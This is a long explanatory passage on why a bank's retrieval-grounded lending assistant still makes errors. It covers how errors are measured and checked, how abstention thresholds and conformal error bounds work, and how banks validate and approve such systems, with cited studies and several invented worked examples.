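Retrieval grounding, which engineers usually call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches documents when a question is asked and bases the model's answer on them. If the lending assistant receives the current policy with each question, for example, the model does not need to have learned the policy in training. RAG corrects most errors that come from missing or outdated facts. It does little for ambiguous questions and weak reasoning, and it adds new errors when it gives the model the wrong document.

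### From a policy document to a cited answer

The software splits the bank's documents into passages in advance, often a few paragraphs each, because the whole collection may be too long to send with every question. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. If the limit for first-time buyers is in one passage and the lower limit for new flats is in the next, the model may receive only the general rule. Its answers will then be right for ordinary cases and wrong for new flats, and the citation will look correct in both.

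Next, the software indexes the passages so it can search them. A common method converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An old policy and its replacement have similar wording and therefore similar embeddings, so if both stay in the index, the software may fetch either. The sign of this failure is a wrong answer that accurately quotes the old policy. To prevent it, the bank can delete old versions, or store an effective date with each passage and search only those in force.

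When an officer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings. It can miss the right passage if, say, the officer types "holiday home" and the policy uses "secondary residence". The model may then answer from a related passage or from its training, and the answer often changes when the officer rewords the question. The search can also return conflicting passages, such as different limits for two regions. The assistant may then switch between the limits when it answers the same question again, or give one without mentioning the other.

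A passage the search finds may still not reach the model, because the software sends it only a limited amount of text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure. Fetching more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but the same study found that better retrieval did not always produce better answers. This may be because the model has to find the relevant sentence among more irrelevant ones.

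When the model then writes its answer, it may ignore the passages and repeat something it learned in training, or stretch a passage to a case it doesn't cover, such as applying the limit for family houses to holiday homes. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traced how information flowed inside models that had received the relevant evidence. For correct answers, the models combined evidence over many internal steps in a way that depended on the question, whereas for wrong answers they used fewer steps and the supplied text dominated. Some errors may therefore come from copying a prominent passage without relating it to the question, and telling the model to rely only on the documents would not correct those.

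Most systems also cite the passage they used, but a real citation may not support the claim. In an example from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. A right answer can also come with a wrong reason. Pesaranghader and Li imagine a model that correctly advises against a mortgage but gives the limit on a ratio of income to loan as 0.7 instead of the guideline's 0.6. A loan officer who applied the wrong limit to the next applicant could make a bad decision.

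The last step is to open the cited passage and confirm that it supports the answer. Officers can do this only if the assistant shows its sources clearly, and Full Fact found that leading chatbots attributed their claims inconsistently.

### What grounding removes, leaves and adds

Supplying the current policy corrected four of the ten invented errors in the earlier table. Retrieval grounding does this automatically if the search finds the right passage, but it does not correct the other six errors.

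Grounding can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as the outdated documents did in the medical experiment described earlier. The risk is smaller for the lending assistant's answers about the bank's policy, because the model never learned most of that policy. It is greater for general facts that the model would otherwise get right, such as whether a driving licence proves identity, if an old memo in the index contradicts them.

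### Measuring each failure separately

The bank can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether to improve the search or the model. In an invented example, the search finds the right passage for 95% of questions. The assistant is wrong 1% of the time when it has that passage and 40% of the time when it doesn't. These figures are separate from the 3.7% error rate in the earlier grading example.

| Right passage | Questions | Error rate | Wrong answers |
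|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 950 | 1% | 9.5 |
| Missed | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 2.95% | 29.5 |

The total error rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295, or 2.95%, and 2 of those percentage points come from questions where retrieval failed. If the bank halved the share of missed passages, the total would fall to about 2.0%. Halving the error rate on questions where retrieval succeeded would lower it only to about 2.5%.

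To get these numbers, someone who knows the policy has to record which passage answers each question in a random sample. A program can then check whether the software sent that passage to the model. Questions that no document answers need their own category, because the model should decline to answer them.

The 40% is the hardest number to measure. A sample of 1,000 questions would contain only about 50 where the search failed, so the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 54%. Testers could get more cases by deliberately removing the right passage and counting how often the assistant still gives a wrong answer. But questions where the search fails on its own may also be harder for the model, so this test could underestimate the error rate.

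Graders should mark separately whether each answer is right and whether the supplied passages support it. An answer can be right but unsupported if it came from the model's training data. The bank should count these answers too, because the model may keep giving them after a policy change makes them wrong.

Finding the cause is harder when the assistant searches several times before it answers, for example to look up how the policy classifies a property and then the limit for that class. A mistake in the first search may become visible only in the final answer, and a later search sometimes repairs it. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps, reran the steps that followed, and tested whether automatic methods could find the fault. One method named the first step in 96% of failures, so it located 91% of the faults planted there and none of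 those planted at the second or third step. In another test, with 51 faults at the second step, the best method found 59% and a language model used as a judge found 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if a bank records every search, it will still need people to work out where many of the errors began.

### The legal research tools of 2024

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy products built on retrieval. Casetext advertised its method as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, reported the first preregistered test of such products, meaning that they committed to their plan before collecting results. The test included bar exam problems and questions about changes in the law.

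In one study, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot, but more often than their vendors' advertising had claimed. The study is more than two years old, so its rates are no guide to current products. A bank can still ask any vendor that makes similar claims for the results of a similar test.

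### HalluHard and the limits of web search

By 2025, models with web search could answer nearly all short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong, so there was little room to improve. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test longer answers. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and Surani. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims.

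For the three subjects other than programming, Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations each and up to five claims from every answer. They counted a claim as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or if the source did not support it. For programming, they checked whole answers for invented packages and functions. They tested two models both with and without web search:

| Share hallucinated | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
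|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by nearly a third for GPT-5.2. In two cases the rate rose slightly, but both increases are small enough to be chance. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 did better with more reasoning than with search, with a rate of 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting and no search. Many legal questions are about how a known rule applies to new facts, and fetching the rule again doesn't help much with that. But GPT-5.2 did worse at medium reasoning effort than at low, and extra effort barely changed the rate for Opus.

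Search was much better at correcting references than at making the claims match them. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, but 51.6% of its claims still had content that the source did not support. About 53 of every 100 claims were hallucinated, and a checker that only confirmed each reference would have passed about 46 of them. For Opus, about 30 of every 100 claims were hallucinated, and the checker would have passed about 23.

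This failure came partly from the tools, which let the models find PDF files but not open them. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models described papers they had not read. Opus's claims matched their sources better than GPT-5.2's did. Fan and colleagues think this is probably because Opus cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. A bank can avoid the PDF problem by giving its assistant the text of each passage.

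These rates are therefore a poor forecast for the lending assistant, which gives short answers from a small set of documents. Fan and colleagues chose obscure subjects to make the test hard, and a claim that its source doesn't support may still be true. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. HalluHard also doesn't check for outdated sources, a risk that matters to a bank. An answer that accurately quotes a superseded policy would pass, because the reference is real and supports the content.

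In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose over the follow-up questions, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. The model receives the whole conversation each time, including its own mistakes. If an officer asks about houses and then types "and flats?", the software should search the policy again for the new question, so that the model has the relevant policy text as well as its previous answer.

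### Checking support automatically

People can't open every citation when the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, so developers use programs to check whether the cited passages support the answers. The simplest is an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether a claim follows from a passage. If the passage sets a limit of 80% for new flats, the model should accept "A buyer of a new flat can borrow 75%" and reject "A buyer of a new flat can borrow 90%". Each claim needs only one quick calculation, but a small classifier can miss a condition or an exception.

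The company Vectara has ranked language models since 2023 with its own hallucination detection model, HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how limitations in existing detectors led Vectara's researchers to build FaithJudge, which gives a language model examples of hallucinations marked by people and uses it as the judge. They report that the examples substantially improved automatic checking. A bank could do the same with answers marked by its own graders.

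Long answers need to be checked claim by claim. In HalluHard, one language model extracts the claims from an answer. Another searches for evidence, up to five times per claim, and stops when it judges the evidence sufficient. The software fetches the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and keeps about 1,500 of the most relevant words. A judge then decides whether the reference is right and whether the source supports the claim. SAFE, an older checker, reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is further down the page.

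To test these checkers, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours marking more than 120 claims from ten answers, and Fan and colleagues compared the results:

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
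| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three checkers were reliable on references and disagreed with the students on 12–18% of the content judgements. With so few claims, the differences between the checkers could be due to chance. The students also disagreed with each other on 7.5% of content judgements, so no checker could have matched both of them perfectly. Agreement rates combine two kinds of mistake, accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones, and a bank needs the rate of each to correct its error rate for the checker's mistakes.

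The lending assistant's checker would have an easier job because it would already have the passage and most answers would contain one claim, but an outdated passage would still cause errors. Pesaranghader and Li suggest comparing answers with an outside source. In their example, a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, and the system looks up the latest figure, 5.00%, and flags the mismatch. For loan limits, the bank could keep a table of current values and use a program to check each number in an answer against it. Someone would have to update the table whenever the policy changed, or the program would flag right answers and pass wrong ones.

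### Whether search makes self-knowledge unnecessary

Yona and colleagues argue that being able to tell what it knows from what it doesn't matters more for a model that can search. Search solves what they call the storage problem, since the model no longer has to hold every fact, but it creates a control problem, because something has to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. They add that a low hallucination rate may only reflect good retrieval, and that a model's poor sense of what it knows becomes visible when a search fails or returns something unexpected.

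In several studies, search agents looked things up far more often than they needed to. Unnecessary searches waste money and can cause errors, because an outdated document can overturn a right answer. Searching too little is also a risk. In an experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. They suspect that the training data usually contains some trace of the real ones, which is enough to encourage a guess. A model that searched only when a subject seemed unfamiliar could therefore fail to search when asked about real but obscure works.

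The bank can settle much of this in advance. It can have the software search the policy for every question, which takes little computation when the collection is small and means the model doesn't have to choose when to search. It can also have the current policy override anything the model learned in training. That rule would be dangerous in a medical assistant, which might retrieve an old guideline, but it suits a subject where the bank itself decides what is true. In a narrow system like this one, the objection that search makes self-knowledge unnecessary is largely right as far as the model's knowledge of its own memory is concerned.

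The assistant still has to detect when the retrieved passages don't answer the question. In the invented case, the search missed the right passage for 50 questions in 1,000, and the assistant got 20 of those wrong. If it had declined all 50, its wrong answers would have fallen from 29.5 to 9.5 per 1,000 questions, about the same as with perfect retrieval, but it would also have withheld 30 right answers.

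## Choosing when to abstain and bounding the errors that remain

The lending assistant should decline a question when the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the expected benefit of a right one. The bank can set the threshold for declining from its own estimates of both, or it can use labelled questions to choose a threshold that keeps the average rate of wrong answers below a target. The second method is mathematically sound, but it guarantees only an average rate, and a system can meet a strict target by declining almost every question.

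### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (Kalai and colleagues proposed this rule for benchmarks, and their 2025 preprint misprints the second penalty as 2.)

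A bank can calculate the threshold t from the time that right answers save and wrong answers waste. In an invented example, a right answer saves a loan officer 5 minutes and a wrong one takes 95 minutes to correct. The penalty is 19 times the reward, so t is 19/20, or 0.95. If declining to answer wastes a minute of the officer's time, the threshold falls to 0.94. A wrong answer about a very large loan could do far more harm than 95 minutes of lost time, so the bank might set a higher threshold for those questions.

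The rule assumes that the bank knows p, and a model's confidence score is often a poor substitute.

### Leaving the decision to the model

The bank could state the payoffs in the prompt and let the model decide when to answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The prompt includes a request for a confidence score and these payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With these payoffs, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

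Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a correct answer. They compared I-CALM with a prompt that gave no special instruction and with one that only told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 0.6% |
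| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No instruction | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Say "I don't know" | 70% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | No instruction | 96% | 68.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99.4% |
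| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 19.5% |

With the plain instruction, Llama declined to answer almost every question, and GPT-5 mini declined more than half of those it would have answered correctly. I-CALM avoided such extreme over-refusal, but between a third and a half of the answers given under it were still wrong.

A bank could get similar results by asking the model for a confidence score and applying the threshold in software. At the same coverage, GPT-5 mini's error rate was 32.3% with this method and 35.5% with I-CALM. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targeted errors 28.7% better on average than the best alternative, but most of that gain came from Llama, the oldest of the three models.

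GPT-5 mini also responded weakly to the stated penalty for wrong answers. With the penalty raised from 1 point to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. It responded more to the reward for declining, but not enough. With 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, it should have declined every question, yet it gave about two thirds of the right answers it could have given. Stating the penalty is therefore no substitute for enforcing a threshold.

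A prompt and a software gate can catch different errors. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a prompt that told the model to abstain without sufficient evidence, a gate that blocked poorly supported answers, and the two combined. The gate scored each answer on agreement among three samples, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. With the prompt alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each refused one of ten answerable questions. The gate alone refused no answerable questions, but it let through wrong answers to seven of ten questions with contradictory sources, because the models picked one source and repeated it consistently. Combining the two stopped all seven errors but did not prevent the one needless refusal. The test had only ten questions of each kind and used old models, but the gate's weakness matters to a bank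 whose search might return both the old and new versions of a policy.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. Asaria and colleagues trained six small models to reply "I'm not sure" to questions where they had given their own answers a low probability. For the largest Llama model, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 45% to 16%, but the model answered only 38% of the questions. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 45 to 6, and right answers from about 55 to 32. The researchers also tried choosing the questions to decline by automatically checking each model's answers against an answer key, and found no detectable difference in results on any of the six models. Training the models harder on the difficult questions, without teaching them to abstain, did not reduce errors.

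### Choosing the threshold from labelled questions

A conformal method works even if the confidence score is badly calibrated, because it uses the score only to rank answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply one to language models. For a bank, the procedure would be:

1. Collect n questions of the kind staff ask, record the assistant's answer and score for each, and have people mark the answers.
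2. Start with a threshold so low that the assistant answers everything, then raise it.
3. Stop as soon as (answered-and-wrong + 1)/(n + 1) is at or below the target.

In the running example, whose figures are invented, the bank labels 999 questions and sets a target of 1%. If the assistant answers them all and gets 37 wrong, the formula gives 38/1,000, or 3.8%. The bank raises the threshold until the assistant answers at most 9 questions wrongly, which gives 10/1,000, or 1%. The chance that it answers the next question wrongly is then at most 1%, or about ten wrong answers in a day of 1,000 questions.

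The proof treats the next question as the thousandth member of the set. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new question is equally likely to be any of the thousand. The formula adds 1 to the error count because the assistant might get the new question wrong. At most 10 of the 1,000 questions can then lead to wrong answers, so the chance that the new one is among them is at most 10 in 1,000. The argument holds even though the bank chose the threshold using only 999 of the questions, because raising the threshold can never add a wrong answer.

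The formula also determines how many labelled questions the bank needs. With fewer than 99, 1/(n + 1) is above 1% even if the assistant makes no errors.

A poor score forces the assistant to decline more questions, but the bound still holds. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Kotte that a system with an error rate of μ must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of questions to guarantee a rate of α without assumptions about the data. Even with a perfect score, the assistant would have to decline 2.7% of questions to cut its error rate from 3.7% to 1%. If it has to decline 20%, most of those refusals are due to flaws in the score.

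Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues scored each answer from Gemini Pro by how many other sampled answers agreed with it. This method misses the worst case, errors that the model repeats with complete confidence, such as the outdated car loan limit that the assistant always gave. If ten of the 999 answers were wrong but had the highest possible score, the bank could meet its 1% error target only by declining every question. The method did better in their own tests, where it kept errors within their target and, on a set with long answers, declined fewer questions than a score based on token probabilities.

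### Why the share of wrong answers is higher

The 1% bound counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines. At 80% coverage, the assistant answers about 799 of the 999 questions, so nine wrong answers are about 1.1% of the answers officers receive. At 20% coverage, the same nine errors would be 4.5% of about 200 answers, but the 1% bound would still hold.

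The standard conformal proof doesn't extend to the officer's rate, because raising the threshold can make that rate worse. Suppose the assistant drafts ten answers and only the highest-scoring one is wrong. The error rate is 10% if it gives all ten, but rises to 100% if the threshold is so high that it gives only that one. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives this lack of monotonicity as the reason the usual finite-sample guarantee fails. It offers an asymptotic guarantee instead, which becomes exact only as the number of labelled questions grows without limit.

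*COIN* (2025) instead uses a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate at which a result as good as the one observed would still be plausible. With 9 wrong answers out of 799, the 95% upper bound is about 2%. For the bound to fall below 1% at a threshold fixed in advance, the assistant could get at most 3 of the 799 wrong.

Sometimes no threshold qualifies. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) records these cases as failures. It also tests Hoeffding's bound, which is simpler. For 799 answers, a 95% Hoeffding bound adds about 4.3 percentage points to the observed error rate, so it could not certify a 1% error rate even if no errors were observed.

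Trying many thresholds and keeping the best also requires a stricter test, because one may pass by luck. Zong and colleagues tried 101 thresholds on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, corrected for the number of attempts, and used a fifth of the PopQA questions for calibration. No threshold met a 10% error target with any of three prompts, so the system would have declined every question. With a 20% target, it answered 16–25% of the remaining questions, and 13–17% of those answers were wrong, which is within the target. This model's confidence scores were too weak to meet the stricter target on such hard questions.

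### Deleting claims until the rest is right

Declining a long answer because of one doubtful sentence wastes the rest of it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete only the doubtful claims. A language model splits each answer into claims and scores each one. For every labelled answer, the researchers find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. With 99 labelled answers and a 90% target, they sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and use the 90th. The threshold a new answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the 90th has at least a 90% chance of being high enough to remove all the new answer's false claims.

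The 90% is the probability that every claim left in the answer is right, which is a much stricter standard for a long answer than having 90% of the claims right.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets and marked the claims by hand. Without filtering, about 25% to 30% of the short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, just under 80% of answers were fully correct without filtering, and removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics questions, removing about 10% of the claims had a similar effect.

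In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and three supposed award nominations. It kept his work at *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching, so the shorter biography is still useful.

Later results on answers that draw on several retrieved documents are much less encouraging. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, on three question sets. These are their results for GPT-4o mini on two of the sets:

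| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Google searches | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Google searches | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| Trivia | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| Trivia | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| Trivia | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

The method counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claim. At the 95% target, 96% of answers for the Google searches therefore met the standard, although nine in ten were empty and only 72% of the rest were free of unsupported claims. Each test used only 30 questions, so the 72% is based on about three non-empty answers per test, averaged over 100 splits of the same data. The score was also crude because it measured how similar a claim was to the documents, and a false loan limit can be very similar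 to a true one.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that small entailment models matched or beat language models at scoring claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But at strict targets, filtering with any of the scores they tested also removed most of the true claims.

Deleting claims can also mislead. For example, the assistant may write that the limit is 90%, except for new flats, where it is 80%. If the filter removes the exception, the remaining text is true, but an officer may still approve a forbidden loan. The same problem arises in reasoning when a filter removes a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

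Short answers have little to delete, so *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones. "Born on 30 July 1942" might become "born in the 1940s". The vaguer date works in a biography, but "the limit is between 75% and 90%" would not help a loan officer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples answers whose claims score well together. It reports more useful answers than deletion at the same target, especially when the claims depend on one another.

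### When the bound does not hold

A conformal bound can be wrong if the labels used to set it are wrong. Liu and colleagues studied systems that turn a question into a database query. Researchers usually label a query right if it returns the same result as a reference query on one test database. But a wrong query can also return that result. For example, searches for loans above $1 million and above $900,000 return the same list if no loan falls between those amounts. Two models had thresholds set to keep errors at 10%, but their actual error rates were 20.0% and 17.2%, based on labels from two database experts. Testing each query on several databases was also unreliable. The experts found errors in 15–18% of the answers that passed and in only about 37% of those that failed.

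With the specificity of 0.97 assumed earlier, the lending assistant's automatic grader would wrongly flag about 24 of the 790 right answers as errors, when the formula allows only 9 errors in total. The bank would have to raise the threshold far higher than necessary or miss its target. People should therefore mark the 999 answers or check the grader's marks.

The bound also assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by setting thresholds on 50 labelled examples from GPT-4 and applying them to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially at strict targets and in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled examples brought the share back to the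 target, but left many more answers empty.

A bank could cause the same kind of shift by changing the model, the policy or the mix of products. The 999 labels would then describe a system or set of questions no longer in use, and the bank would need new labels. Some researchers try to do without a fixed set of labels. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies abstention when questions can change arbitrarily and the system learns only from the results of its own choices. A lending assistant gets little such feedback because officers miss many of its errors.

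Even if nothing changes, the 1% is an average over all sets of 999 questions the bank might have drawn. A lucky sample can make a threshold look safer than it is. With 9 errors in 999, the true rate at a fixed threshold could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. If the bank wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it should allow no more than 4 errors.

The 1% is also an average across all question types. If all nine errors fell among the 50 or so labelled questions about the largest loans, the assistant would be wrong on 18% of them and still meet the overall target. Error rates differ this much between groups in practice. Before abstention training, the largest Llama model that Asaria and colleagues tested was wrong on 89% of questions about the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% of questions about the most popular quarter.

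The bank can set a separate threshold for each group, but it then needs labeled questions from each group. With 50 labeled questions about the largest loans, the lowest target the formula allows is 1/51, or about 2%, and that requires the assistant to answer none of them wrongly. To reach 1%, the bank would have to label at least 49 more of these questions or send every question about the largest loans to a person.

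## Approving and monitoring a system that still makes errors

With the threshold from the running example, the lending assistant answers about 800 questions a day and gets about nine wrong, or 1.1%. These figures are invented. The bank has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable, and for which questions, and how it would notice if the rate rose. Banks already use model validation for such decisions, but its stages change when the bank expects errors and the outputs are sentences.

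### What to test, and the evidence behind each framework

A review of conceptual soundness normally examines the theory behind a model's calculation, but for a language model it becomes a written case for why the system suits its intended use. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025) keep the three parts of validation from SR 11-7 and list tests for generative AI under each. They want validators to question the choice of model, prompts and settings, and to compare the system with a simpler one. For the lending assistant, the simpler system could be a search page that displays the relevant policy passage without generating text. If officers find loan limits almost as quickly that way, the bank has little reason to accept the assistant's errors.

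The case has to cover the whole system. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue that a financial application can fail in its search, its instructions or its rules for passing questions to people, even if the language model is strong. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether AI agents followed banking conduct rules when the harness changed, meaning the software around a model that supplies the policy and may review the model's actions. Changing the harness had a small effect on average but a large one for some models, so a validation with one harness does not carry over to another.

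Outcomes analysis becomes the marking of samples, as described earlier. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept automatic hallucination tests but say that people must always mark a sample too, to find out how often the tests are wrong. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, automate more of the work. Their method, from researchers at Wells Fargo and the software company H2O.ai, has four steps:

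1. Group the bank's documents by topic, and have a language model write test questions from every group.
2. Score each answer automatically, for example on how well the documents support it.
3. Use human marks on a sample to convert the scores into probabilities that a person would approve the answer.
4. Apply a conformal method to find the answers that the scores cannot classify with enough confidence, and send those to people.

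This method finds weak topics that a random sample might barely cover. But questions written for testing are a poor substitute for those that staff type, so a bank could use the method to search for weaknesses and estimate its error rate from real questions.

Breeden (2025), whose firm sells AI monitoring, among other products, prioritizes monitoring over pre-launch validation in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*. One of his reasons is that language models keep learning from new data once in use, but most commercial models' parameters stay fixed until the vendor releases a new version. A pre-launch test still goes out of date because the questions, documents and model versions change.

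Of the frameworks compared here, only *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports error rates from a bank. It describes a pilot at an unnamed large global bank.

| Framework | What it tests | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pesaranghader and Li (CIBC) | Signs of error traced to the model, the prompt or the data, then tested again after a fix | A case study on extracting data from documents, with benefits listed but no error rates |
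| Breeden | Live answers, checked against written assertions and the bank's records | Studies of human monitors, but no test of his own system |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Design, marked outputs, controls and the monitoring plan | A review of methods, without results |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | Relevance, support and completeness, by topic | Mainly illustrative charts |
| Payzun and colleagues | Data, design, performance, governance and software | The researchers' experience with banks |
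| Ali and colleagues | Results against thresholds agreed in advance | Human-marked error rates, without sample sizes |

The frameworks are useful as checklists, but none of them shows that a bank that follows it has fewer harmful errors than one that does not.

### Setting a tolerable error rate for each use

The same error rate can be acceptable for one use and dangerous for another. FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial firms, gives hypothetical examples. If a model writes risk software that calls a nonexistent function, the program will probably fail when someone runs it. If a model adds a false bankruptcy to the summary of a loan application, no such failure reveals the error, and the bank may unfairly refuse the loan.

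Approval should therefore depend on the harm from errors that nobody catches. Ali and colleagues estimate the chance that an error reaches a decision as

hallucination rate × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)

Multiplying this by the harm gives the average loss per answer. A bank that knows how much loss it will tolerate can then work backwards:

tolerable error rate = tolerable loss per answer ÷ (harm × (1 − catch rate))

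In this invented example, the bank tolerates an average loss of $1 per answer because the assistant saves more than that in staff time.

| Use | Harm of an undetected error | Tolerable rate with no check | Tolerable rate if officers catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right form | $20 | 5% | 25% |
| Limit on an ordinary mortgage | $500 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Limit on one of the largest loans | $50,000 | 0.002% | 0.01% |

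If the assistant had a 1.1% error rate on every kind of question, the bank could approve it for finding forms. It would narrowly miss the target for ordinary mortgages, even with the check. For the largest loans, showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 marked answers without an error. Staff ask about 50 such questions a day, so collecting that many answers would take 600 days. The bank should therefore send these questions to a person. The formula also has limits at high error rates, since officers would stop using an assistant that was wrong 25% of the time.

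Breeden also suggests using human performance as the standard, a comparison that banks often omit. He reports that call centre staff give customers wrong information surprisingly often. The bank could check a sample of answers from the staff who now handle policy questions. If 3% of those answers are wrong, rejecting an assistant with a 1.1% error rate would probably lead to more errors.

Ali and colleagues want the business, the model's owner and the risk department to agree on two thresholds before anyone sees the results. The bank rejects a system that fails the outer threshold and can approve one that passes the inner threshold for wide use. If a system falls between the two, the bank can approve it with a deadline for improvement and either extra review or a narrower scope. The bank bases its decision on the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, so a system is unlikely to pass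 a small test by luck.

In the pilot, two models drafted sections of credit memos, the documents that analysts write to support lending decisions. The outer threshold for unsupported sentences was 10% and the inner one 5%. The rates were 1.6% for Gemini 2.5 and 3.2% for Llama 4, both well below the inner threshold, but the bank did not record how many sentences people had marked. If Gemini's rate came from 2 unsupported sentences in 125, the 95% interval would reach 5.6%, which is above the inner threshold, and the model would get only conditional approval. The rates are also per sentence, so the share of sections with at least one error would be higher.

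Writing down the thresholds exposed mistakes before any testing. In one workflow, the inner threshold was looser than the outer one. In another, the original design had the model score its own hallucinations.

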